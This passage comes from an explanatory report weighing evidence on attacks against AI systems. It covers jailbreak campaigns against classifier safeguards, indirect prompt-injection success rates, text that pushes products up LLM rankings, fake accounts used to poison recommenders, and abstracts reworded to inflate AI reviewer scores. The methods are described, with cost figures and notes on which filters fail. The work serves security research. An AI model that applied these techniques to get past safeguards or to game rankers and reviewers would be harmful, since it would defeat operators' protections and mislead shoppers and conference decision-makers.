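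The absolute totals also warrant caution. By the paper's formula and typical text lengths, running the 8-billion-parameter judge once takes about 32 trillion operations, more than the paper reports for several entire attacks. Someone who reads the responses personally also doesn't need a judge model.

Counting computation is better than counting calls when the experimenter runs every model involved, as with an open-weight target or a surrogate used for practice, because hardware is then the main expense. It also suits comparisons between methods whose steps take very different amounts of computation. Calls are the better unit for a commercial target because outsiders can't count its operations.

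### Who decides what counts as success

Nearly every percentage above depends on an automated judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 responses and compared six judges with the majority view. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often but wrongly labeled 16% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Chao's team chose Llama Guard, which made that mistake on only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. For their main experiment, He and colleagues used a later version of Llama Guard.

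Nguyen and colleagues show that judges can disagree widely. They used three to score the same attacks on three small models. One attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a check that looks only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the responses were. They also read one target's 50 responses to that attack and found that 31 merely restated the request.

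The effect of such errors on a single-try success rate is easy to write down. Let α be the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the expected measured rate is then

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Two models with the same true rate of 50% can therefore score 60% and 46% with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both, if it mostly flags safe responses by mistake on one model and mostly misses unsafe responses on the other. The formula can also reveal when a judge's error rate on a labelled sample doesn't hold for the full benchmark. The judge that Maple and colleagues used wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a human-labelled sample. At that rate no model could score below 37.9% unsafe, yet the benchmark's average under attack was 18.7%. The labelled sample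 was presumably much harder to judge than the full set.

False successes most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human readers agreed with an automated judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 responses it had marked as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection from this material. The finding covers only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful or nearly had, and ordinary refusals are far easier to classify. But a search stops when its judge marks a response as harmful, so these harder cases are the ones counted as successes. In one comparison, repeated sampling had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false successes and the lowest after it.

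Accumulated judge errors could also account for some of the steady rise in the Fair-ASR study's repeated-sampling figures between 10 and 100 calls, and He and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts. ReNeLLM's result is less vulnerable to these errors because it needed only about four calls per request. On Claude, one of the newer models, the ranking of two methods depended on the scoring scheme. Under GPT-4o's strict scoring, the combined method was slightly ahead of tree search, 46% to 43%. When GPT-4o instead gave partial credit for specific and convincing answers, tree search led by 0.58 to 0.46.

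Repeating a request still works under a stricter judge, though less often. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to an old Llama 2 model 100 times each. The model had refused all 50 when asked once. With repetition, all 50 succeeded according to the refusal-phrase check, and half did according to the stricter language-model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the figure at about 42%.

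### Flags, accounts and conversations

These budgets include no penalty for flagged queries, so the expected loss *E[L]* in the cost formula is zero. In the Claude tests, He and colleagues found that the service's content filter blocked 40% of the combined method's calls, or about 14 for every successful jailbreak. Without the component that hurt the method's performance, the filter blocked 15%, or about three per success. If a provider closed an account after ten blocked calls, the full method would use up more than one account per jailbreak, and the reduced version about a third of one. Evidence from attempts against live safeguards, where such losses do occur, is separate from these tests.

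*A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to suspended accounts. This may help explain why so much of the evidence comes from small open models, which researchers can use without risking a ban.

These tests also leave out multi-turn conversations. Each target call in the Fair-ASR study contained only the current prompt, and He and colleagues list multi-turn attacks as a gap. Maple and colleagues exclude them as well. A ten-turn conversation uses as many target calls as ten separate attempts, but the target's earlier replies remain in the context and may make the next one easier or harder to obtain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories", based on offline tests and on testing by its own staff and outsiders.

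## Paid and official attempts to break live safeguards

Most laboratory tests run a set method for up to about 100 calls per request, often against a model without its outer safeguards. Developers and governments also ask skilled people to break the safeguards on products that are in use or about to be released. These testers can spend a week on one idea, drop it and invent another, and a bounty program may pay them tens of thousands of dollars if they succeed. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker could do, but are harder to compare because the testers, rules and targets change from one campaign to the next.

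The main obstacle in many of these campaigns is a classifier, a separate model that checks the user's messages and the target model's replies and estimates how likely they are to contain forbidden material. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service blocks the request or cuts off the answer, even if the target model would have complied.

### Anthropic's public challenge and bounties

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited the public to get past its Constitutional Classifier filters and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. Four people got answers to all eight questions within seven days, but participants found only one universal jailbreak.

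*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later campaigns against four versions of the safeguard. Participants again faced eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the top prize ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. A break counted as high-risk if one attack answered more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column counts attacks that reached that level of detail on all eight.

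| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk breaks | Queries per break | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging for Anthropic, but it is based on few breaks. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The production version may well be the strongest of the four, but one break is too few to show it. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The lower reward may have led some people to stop pursuing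 partial breaks.

The four universal jailbreaks against the first version took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the one against the second version took 100. The only high-risk break of the production version took 30 hours, but participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on that campaign. An attacker can't know in advance that they will be the one who succeeds, so the finder's 30 hours understate the effort they should expect. The total may overstate it for an expert, since it includes the hours of people with little chance of success.

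A universal jailbreak may have existed even where the last column shows zero. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks of a kind that had beaten the first version. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs reliable instructions would have to use more queries to check them, or find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

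### What a bounty reveals about the price of an attack

If someone claims a bounty, the developer learns that at least one capable person thought the money, the publicity or the puzzle worth the effort. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, because people decide whether to take part based on their chance of winning as well as the prize the developer set. Suppose a hacker values an hour at $50 and sees a 2% chance of winning $35,000. The expected prize is $700, which pays for 14 hours, about half the time the average universal jailbreak took against the first version. The hacker might reasonably give up even if they could have broken the safeguard with more time.

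The developer gets the failed attempts almost free. At the same $50 an hour, the 1,736 hours participants spent on the production version were worth about $87,000. If one person had won the full $35,000, the prize would have come to $20 for each of those hours.

Participants also work under different conditions from a criminal. In the later campaigns, Anthropic gave them free access to the guarded model, which removes the cost of target calls from the formula, and the sample questions saved them some guesswork. A criminal has to pay for calls and replace banned accounts, but might need an answer to only one question and accept less detail. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may prefer to use or sell it rather than report it. An attack could therefore cost more or less than $35,000.

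### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak them. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

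Part of that rise came from having to invent an attack instead of reusing one. The experts broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to devise a new jailbreak for the second. If that jailbreak became public before the developer fixed the flaw, the next person might again need only minutes.

The strong protection covers a narrow range of requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team (staff who simulate attacks), said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much each company has invested in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of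 the variation in how well they resisted attack.

The newest figure is from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), which reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. If hacking was among the requests reported to take 10 minutes in the earlier talk, developers may have extended their stronger protection beyond biology. But the article gives one time for one system, and the earlier model may have come from another company.

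Davies calls the time needed to break a safeguard a rough metric, and the team's methods improve along with the defenses. Its members also work on this full-time and sometimes have help that no outsider gets. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some of its protections and enforcement during testing. Seven hours for such a team is therefore consistent with thousands of hours for a large group of bounty hunters. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

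In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against two live filters. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the one OpenAI used for GPT-5. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the attack, which set off many flags, and they ran it on accounts exempt from bans. The query fees are therefore a small part of what such an attack requires. If only one query in a hundred drew a flag and a provider closed an account after ten flags, 660,000 queries would use up 660 accounts.

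### Contracted testers and disputed breaks

Developers also hire firms to attack a model before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports on testers who tried to get the model's help with hacking. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make it produce exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. Another, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

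Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy also allows. Four of those ended in a working exploit, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, and on that view the safeguards held.

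What counts as a jailbreak is just as unclear in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak within days of the launch of Fable 5, the previous version, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, noting that the field has not agreed on one. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much labor it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By the last two criteria, a jailbreak that took months to develop is less severe than one anybody can copy from a web page, even if both get the same answers from the model.

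### Success by number of attempts

Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now show how risk grows with repeated attempts. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the model withholds harmful help in all *n* attempts, which is one minus the share in which at least one attempt succeeds. These tests exclude the classifiers that protect the live product.

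The most comparable figures are for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of about 1,800 such attacks that it selected from public competitions. The table gives the estimated chance, in percent, that at least one attempt succeeds. The Gemini result comes from Anthropic's card.

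| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0 |

The companies did not all test with the same safeguards on, so small differences between their results mean little. Within a row, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt on Fable 5 had an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.6% of the time. The reported 6.5% is lower, as expected when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

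These attacks are fixed in advance. In a harder test, Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on the test scenarios and allows it 200 attempts at each. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

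Fable 5.1 had the opposite pattern. In the screen-based test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. In coding, Anthropic ran two versions of the attacker, with and without an additional filter that looks for injected instructions:

| Coding test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker, no filter | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
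| Older attacker, filter | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no filter | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, filter | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

The filter removed just over three quarters of the successful attempts by both attackers. It prevented any success in 13 scenarios that the older attacker would otherwise have broken, but in only two for the stronger one. An attacker who succeeds once in eight tries is still very likely to succeed at least once in 200, even after losing three quarters of those successes.

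In the unfiltered runs, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a classifier flags a request as risky. In this test, the classifier guarded against one kind of misuse but passed most of the work to a model that was easier to attack in another way. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, partly because real attackers seldom know the exact system they are attacking.

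## Tests of pushing a product up an AI recommendation list

A seller who wants a higher rank doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because the shopping assistant reads whatever description the seller has written. Success depends on how far the wording moves the product up the list. Measured gains range from almost nothing to first place in four out of five cases, and much of that range comes from how researchers set up the test.

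### How a model ranks a list

A typical shopping assistant first uses a conventional search engine to pick a short list of candidates, often about ten. A language model then reads the shopper's request and every candidate's name and description, and lists the products in order of preference. The model doesn't score each product separately, so rewording one description can change the ranking of several products at once.

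Nimase and colleagues report normalized rank gain, in which a move from last place to first scores 1. Moving from seventh to fourth in a list of ten scores 3/9, or 0.33. Small averages can still be substantial because every product in every list is targeted in turn. The average starting point is therefore near the middle, and even an edit that always reached first place would average only about 0.5.

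### Search against one-shot rewriting

GEO-Bench has 729 targets, mostly products, in 83 lists of seven to ten items. It compares 15 methods, which differ in what the seller needs to know. Ten of them have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the description once in a fixed style, with no contact with the ranking model. Two have a small Llama model add a persuasive passage. One of these uses its only draft, while the other is TAP, the tree search from the jailbreak tests, which has the ranking model rank each draft in two shuffled lists and develops the best ones further. The last three methods use the ranking model's weights to calculate which words to append. They include StealthRank, which Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, introduced, and RAF, from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*

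The main ranking model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how the same texts did on GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | What it uses | Average gain | Moved to first place | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Rankings of its drafts | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | One rewrite | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Rewrite with quotations | One rewrite | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
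| Authoritative rewrite | One rewrite | 0.083 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Added summary for AI readers | One rewrite | 0.079 | 15% | 0.079 |
| Single persuasive draft | One draft | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| StealthRank | Model weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| RAF | Model weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |

Tree search used 74 rankings per product on average and gained about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The single draft came from the same helper model, so tree search's advantage came from writing many drafts and keeping those that ranked higher. Single drafts by a larger helper, GPT-4o-mini, gained only 0.042, so a larger model did not make up for the lack of feedback.

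Rewriting looks far more efficient than tree search. Tree search used about 310 rankings for each product it moved to first place, while the combined rewrite needed between four and five rewrites per such product and no rankings. The combined rewrite's average gain was 0.054 lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for the 276 comparisons they made.

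On GPT-4o-mini, the two methods tied. The search had developed its text on Llama, so this result shows how well that text transferred, and a search run directly against GPT-4o-mini might have done better. The same texts gained 0.160 on a Qwen model and 0.187 on a Mistral model, about as much as on Llama, so a seller could develop text on a free open model before using it on another.

### Why access to the weights did not help

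Someone with a model's weights can calculate how each possible piece of text would change its output. But the calculation applies to one exact input, including the operator's instructions to the ranking model, which sellers don't normally see. In GEO-Bench, three weight-based methods each tuned text under their own instructions and were then tested under different ones. Most of the benefit disappeared, while ordinary persuasive prose kept working. Product order can't explain the loss, because all three methods shuffled the list while tuning. Tree search had no access to the operator's instructions either, but every ranking it received came from a model that was following them.

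Nimase and colleagues did not tune any text with both the weights and the real instructions, so the weights may be much more useful to someone who has both. The size of RAF's disadvantage also depends on how the results are averaged, because more than half the targets come from one dataset on which RAF did well. Weighting every target equally, instead of every dataset, raises RAF's gain from 0.026 to 0.097, which is above the single draft but still below tree search and most of the better rewrites. StealthRank and RAF, which use the weights, also took more computing time than tree search, at about 430 and 400 GPU-hours compared with about 300.

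### How the evaluation script changed the result

Nimase and colleagues also scored the same StealthRank texts on the same model with two evaluation scripts. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script but 0.05 with GEO-Bench's, and on one dataset it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The scripts laid out the product list and worded the shopper's request differently, and StealthRank's used a message format meant for an older Llama model. GEO-Bench's script also took the median over ten product orders. Nobody tested these differences one at a time, so the main cause of the gap is unknown.

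Results varied similarly in earlier papers. Tang and colleagues reported that StealthRank brought products to an average rank of 1.46 out of ten on the Llama model. When Xing and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled lists, StealthRank's average ranks on that model ranged from 5.2 to 7.3 across three product categories, compared with an expected 5.5 for an unedited product. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier practice of always placing the target product last, but Tang and colleagues say they tested it at random positions.

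RAF's gain also shrank when it was retested. The averages in Xing and colleagues' own test imply a gain of about 0.20, but GEO-Bench measured 0.02 on the same dataset. Xiyang Hu co-wrote all three papers, so these corrections come partly from a researcher whose own methods they make look weaker. A seller faces the same uncertainty, because the live assistant uses different instructions that the seller hasn't seen.

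### Specific requests and rival sellers

The requests in GEO-Bench are generic, such as asking for a blender without giving further details. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,900 queries across product recommendation and question answering, including real Amazon searches. It measured how many places earlier a model's answer cited a document after the document was rewritten. On GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting style and subject area gave a statistically significant improvement. The largest was 0.36 places, from adding a summary to retail listings. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no style helped significantly, and every style moved retail products down by an average of 0.29 to 0.82 places.

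These results are much weaker than GEO-Bench's, even for the same styles. The combined rewrite gained 0.18 places on retail listings in Puerto and colleagues' test. In GEO-Bench, it gained about 1.6 places on a small sample from the same collection, though with a different ranking model and a mixture of subjects. The requests probably account for part of the gap. If a shopper asks only for "a product", without naming a size or a use, the model has little to go on except how appealing each description sounds.

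A product's position in the list given to the model affected its ranking more than any rewrite of its text. When Puerto and colleagues moved an unedited retail product to the front of the list that GPT-4o-mini received, the product rose an average of 2.77 places in the model's ranking. A seller may gain more from conventional search engine optimization, which tries to improve a page's place in the search results, than from text aimed at the language model.

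Puerto and colleagues also tested what happens when competitors adopt the same method. A lone adopter gained the most, and the average gain per adopter fell towards zero as all ten competitors joined in. If the model ranks every product, this is unavoidable, because every place one product gains is lost by another. A seller who wants to stay ahead may have to repeat the 74-ranking search whenever rivals rewrite their listings.

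### Commercial models and live search engines

The highest success rates come from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 on lists of ten Amazon products. A helper model added text to the target product's listing, then revised it based on the new ranking. With the better of two writing styles for each case, the target reached first place 80.3% of the time and the top three 86.6%.

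The target product always started last and never reached the top five without an edit, so moving it to first place is a large change. But the text had to work for only one request and one set of rivals in a known order, whereas GEO-Bench scores each text over ten orders. One of the two styles also imitates a buyer's account of using the product, which goes well beyond rewording true facts. A third approach tuned strings of characters using the weights of a small surrogate model and reached first place only about a third of the time. That fits GEO-Bench's finding that feedback from the real ranking model is more useful than another model's weights.

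Some researchers have tested manipulation on live search products. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr biased the answers of Bing Copilot and Perplexity by editing web pages. Their experiments used 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news, according to Puerto and colleagues, and relied on hand-written instructions hidden in the pages. Pfrommer and colleagues found that text from tree search on product rankings also worked on live conversational search engines. More recent measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that live engines filter out older tricks for fooling search engines but still let through text aimed at the model that writes the answer. These studies show that the manipulation can work outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of how many attempts an ordinary seller would need.

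All four language models in GEO-Bench date from 2024, and those in the Amazon test date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest GEO-Bench model to influence, with no method gaining more than 0.099 on it. These results are too little evidence to predict how the flagship models of late 2026 would behave.

### What filters catch

An operator could screen listings before the ranking model reads them. Nimase and colleagues first tried a filter based on a list of promotional words and phrases, which flagged 6% of unedited descriptions. They then set their detector of text meant to influence rankings to the same false-positive rate. The detector is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge model. To measure what a seller would still gain, they replaced each flagged text with the original. The last column shows the results with both filters together, which flagged about 10% of unedited descriptions.

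| Method | Flagged by judge | Gain before filtering | After judge | After word list | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama helper | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen helper | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite with quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
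| Authoritative rewrite | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Changing the helper model cut the judge's detection rate from 60% to 22% with almost no loss in rank. The judge flagged 31% of the combined rewrites, but most of those had failed to promote their product, so nearly all the gain remained. The word list worked much better against these rewrites because they often used stock sales language. A third filter, which looks for improbable sequences of words, caught only the texts tuned with model weights, because the other methods in the table produced text that was more predictable than the originals.

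A 6% false-positive rate would also harm honest sellers, since it would wrongly flag 60,000 listings in a catalogue of a million unmanipulated ones. The rate may also be hard to control. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of unedited descriptions on four datasets, then applied it to the fifth. In the worst case, it flagged 43% of the unedited descriptions there. None of the methods had used the judge's verdicts as feedback, so the filters would probably catch fewer texts from a seller who tested and revised them against a similar judge.

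In September 2026, Li and colleagues published GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten to influence AI answers. They argue that fact-checking can't identify rewritten pages whose facts are unchanged, and that a filter for statistics, citations or a confident tone would also remove good sources. They instead trained a small ranking model to prefer original pages to optimized versions of them. They also gave the answer-writing model guidelines on using sources, which another model compiled by comparing successful and failed defences. Across seven rewriting methods and five language models, two of them closed commercial models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%. The defended systems kept 94.12% of their use of legitimate evidence.

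That is a much better trade-off than GEO-Bench's filters achieved, although the two studies measure different things. GEO Defender was trained on only 36 examples, yet it also worked against rewriting methods that weren't among them. But it demotes a style of writing that honest businesses may also use. A seller who can query the defended engine would also see which wording still works.

### Recommenders that learn from user histories

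Many online shops recommend products based on what each customer bought or viewed before. A seller can edit the product's title here too, but the system also learns from which items appear together in customers' histories. The seller can influence those histories only by forging some with fake accounts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, tested such an attack on systems built from language models. The attacker could see 20% of the real interactions and make a limited number of queries, but knew neither the target's weights nor its instructions. The queries helped train a surrogate model, which guided the choice of items for the fake accounts' histories. A helper model rewrote the product titles. There were 2% as many fake accounts as real users, and each fake account had as many interactions as an average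 customer. For the Amazon beauty dataset, with 40,226 users, that means about 800 accounts and 7,000 forged interactions.

Zhao and colleagues tried to promote five of the least popular items in each dataset, but the items were still rarely recommended. On the beauty dataset, the attack raised the rate at which they appeared in a user's top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from roughly 4 appearances to 16 if those rates held for all users. On a book dataset, the items never reached the top ten, with or without the attack, though their rate for the top 50 rose from zero to 0.0657%. The items appeared more often as the number of fake accounts increased from 0.5% to 2% of users.

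In *GEO-Bench*, by contrast, a single rewrite moved 22% of targets to first place without any fake accounts. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a target in a list of ten has already passed the search stage, while the beauty recommender chooses among 54,542 items. The difference in cost is clearer, because forged histories add the price of creating and maintaining accounts to the cost formula. Forged histories also affect recommendations only after the operator trains the system on them, and unlike a rewritten description, they leave suspicious accounts that the operator can look for.

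Attackers can also use feedback to refine their attacks on these recommenders, but existing tests give them unusual powers. *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to insert words into a recommender's instructions or items into a user's history. The language model improved its choices using the probabilities that the recommender assigned to its outputs. An ordinary seller can't see those probabilities or edit another customer's history. The attack's goal was also to make recommendations worse in general, which would not by itself promote anyone's product.

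## Tests of raising an AI reviewer's score

Like sellers, authors can test drafts on a stand-in model before submitting them to the actual AI reviewer, but they get back a score and a written review instead of a rank.

### How conferences use AI reviews, and how authors rehearse

At the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, every paper that reached full review received an AI review as well as human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. At Agents4Science, a new conference for AI-generated research, three models reviewed each submission, and papers that scored above 4.0 went on to human experts.

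Many reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. Li and colleagues, in their study of gaming AI peer review, cite an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and helped with about another third. Such detectors make mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of this field, describe an analysis of ICLR 2024 that had to infer which reviews involved AI. Papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that authors have changed official decisions by manipulating AI reviewers.

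An author can test a paper on an AI reviewer before submitting it, because conferences publish their reviewing guidelines and rating scales, and anyone can pay to use the models. Asking an AI for reviews before submitting is ordinary behaviour, and some conferences even provide them. In 2026, ICML and STOC, conferences on machine learning and theoretical computer science, offered authors feedback from a Google tool before submission. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found it helpful and 87.3% said it made their paper clearer. Among authors with theory papers, 35.4% discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

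### Rewording only the abstract

Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their search, described earlier, used 120 reviews per run, which cost about $1 and took five minutes for a ten-page paper. After each round, the version with the highest average score replaced the current abstract if it scored higher.

The main test used 80 rejected papers, half written by people and half by AI, and three ways of rewording. One kept the meaning exactly, one wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. For about 38% of the papers, at least one of the three produced a statistically significant rise in score. Reaching that rate requires three runs per paper, which took 360 reviews with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 480 with GPT 5.4 Mini, because one of the GPT runs tried twice as many versions.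 If every 120 reviews cost about $1, an author would spend $3 to $4 per paper, or roughly $8 to $11 for each paper whose score rose significantly.

Some of these successes are due to luck. Each of the three new abstracts had up to a 5% chance of passing the significance test without being any better than the original, so at most 15% of papers would pass by luck alone. Counting any rise in the average score as a success gave a rate above 60%, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because one of the new abstracts would score highest 75% of the time if all four were equally good and never tied.

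Among the papers that passed the significance test, the average score rose by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. If the other papers gained nothing, the average rises over all 80 would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a very low first score is more likely to be partly bad luck that will not recur.

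The method did worse on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, using only the strongest way of rewording. It succeeded on four with Gemini and on one with GPT, and one in 20 is what a 5% significance test would produce by chance. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads. A larger budget may help when the usual search fails. On one paper where that search had not raised the score significantly, about 17 times the budget increased the gain from half a point to roughly one and a half points.

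Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a longer search on abstracts, with 2,048 reviews per paper. The helper model saw earlier versions with their scores and tried to write one that would score higher. For papers in the ICLR format, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 out of ten, depending on the helper. When the helper wrote the same number of paraphrases without seeing any scores, the average reached only 4.6, so most of the gain came from the feedback. Kaneko used only papers that initially scored below half marks, so regression to the mean could again account for part of the rise, but it would affect both methods equally.

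### Transfer to an unknown reviewer

An author who tunes an abstract on their own AI reviewer usually doesn't know which model or instructions the conference will use. Li and colleagues tuned abstracts on one reviewer, then tested them on a larger model from the same company, on a model from another company, and with review instructions that were either much simpler or more elaborate. The success rate generally fell, but papers that still succeeded gained about as much as before. The size of the gain depended on the new reviewer. Abstracts tuned on GPT gained more when Gemini reviewed them, while those tuned on Gemini gained less when GPT reviewed them.

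In Kaneko's tests, abstracts tuned to raise one AI reviewer's score also scored higher with other reviewers, but by less. Unedited papers averaged 2.7 across five conferences with different scales. Tuned abstracts averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer they were tuned on and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers, so about 30% to 60% of the average gain carried over. Keeping the reviewing model secret therefore gives a conference only partial protection.

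Models' similar preferences probably explain some of this transfer. In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of a GPT and a Claude reviewer, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. Knowing what one model likes therefore helps an author predict what other models will like, more than it would with human reviewers.

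### How far scores move when nobody edits the paper

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, on 984 papers submitted to the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third had been rejected. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, chose one edit in response to its own review, and reviewed the new version, for ten rounds. As a baseline, it also re-reviewed the unedited papers. The table compares the first score with the last. The effect size is the average change in score, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

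| What happened between reviews | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |
| Looser editing instructions | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

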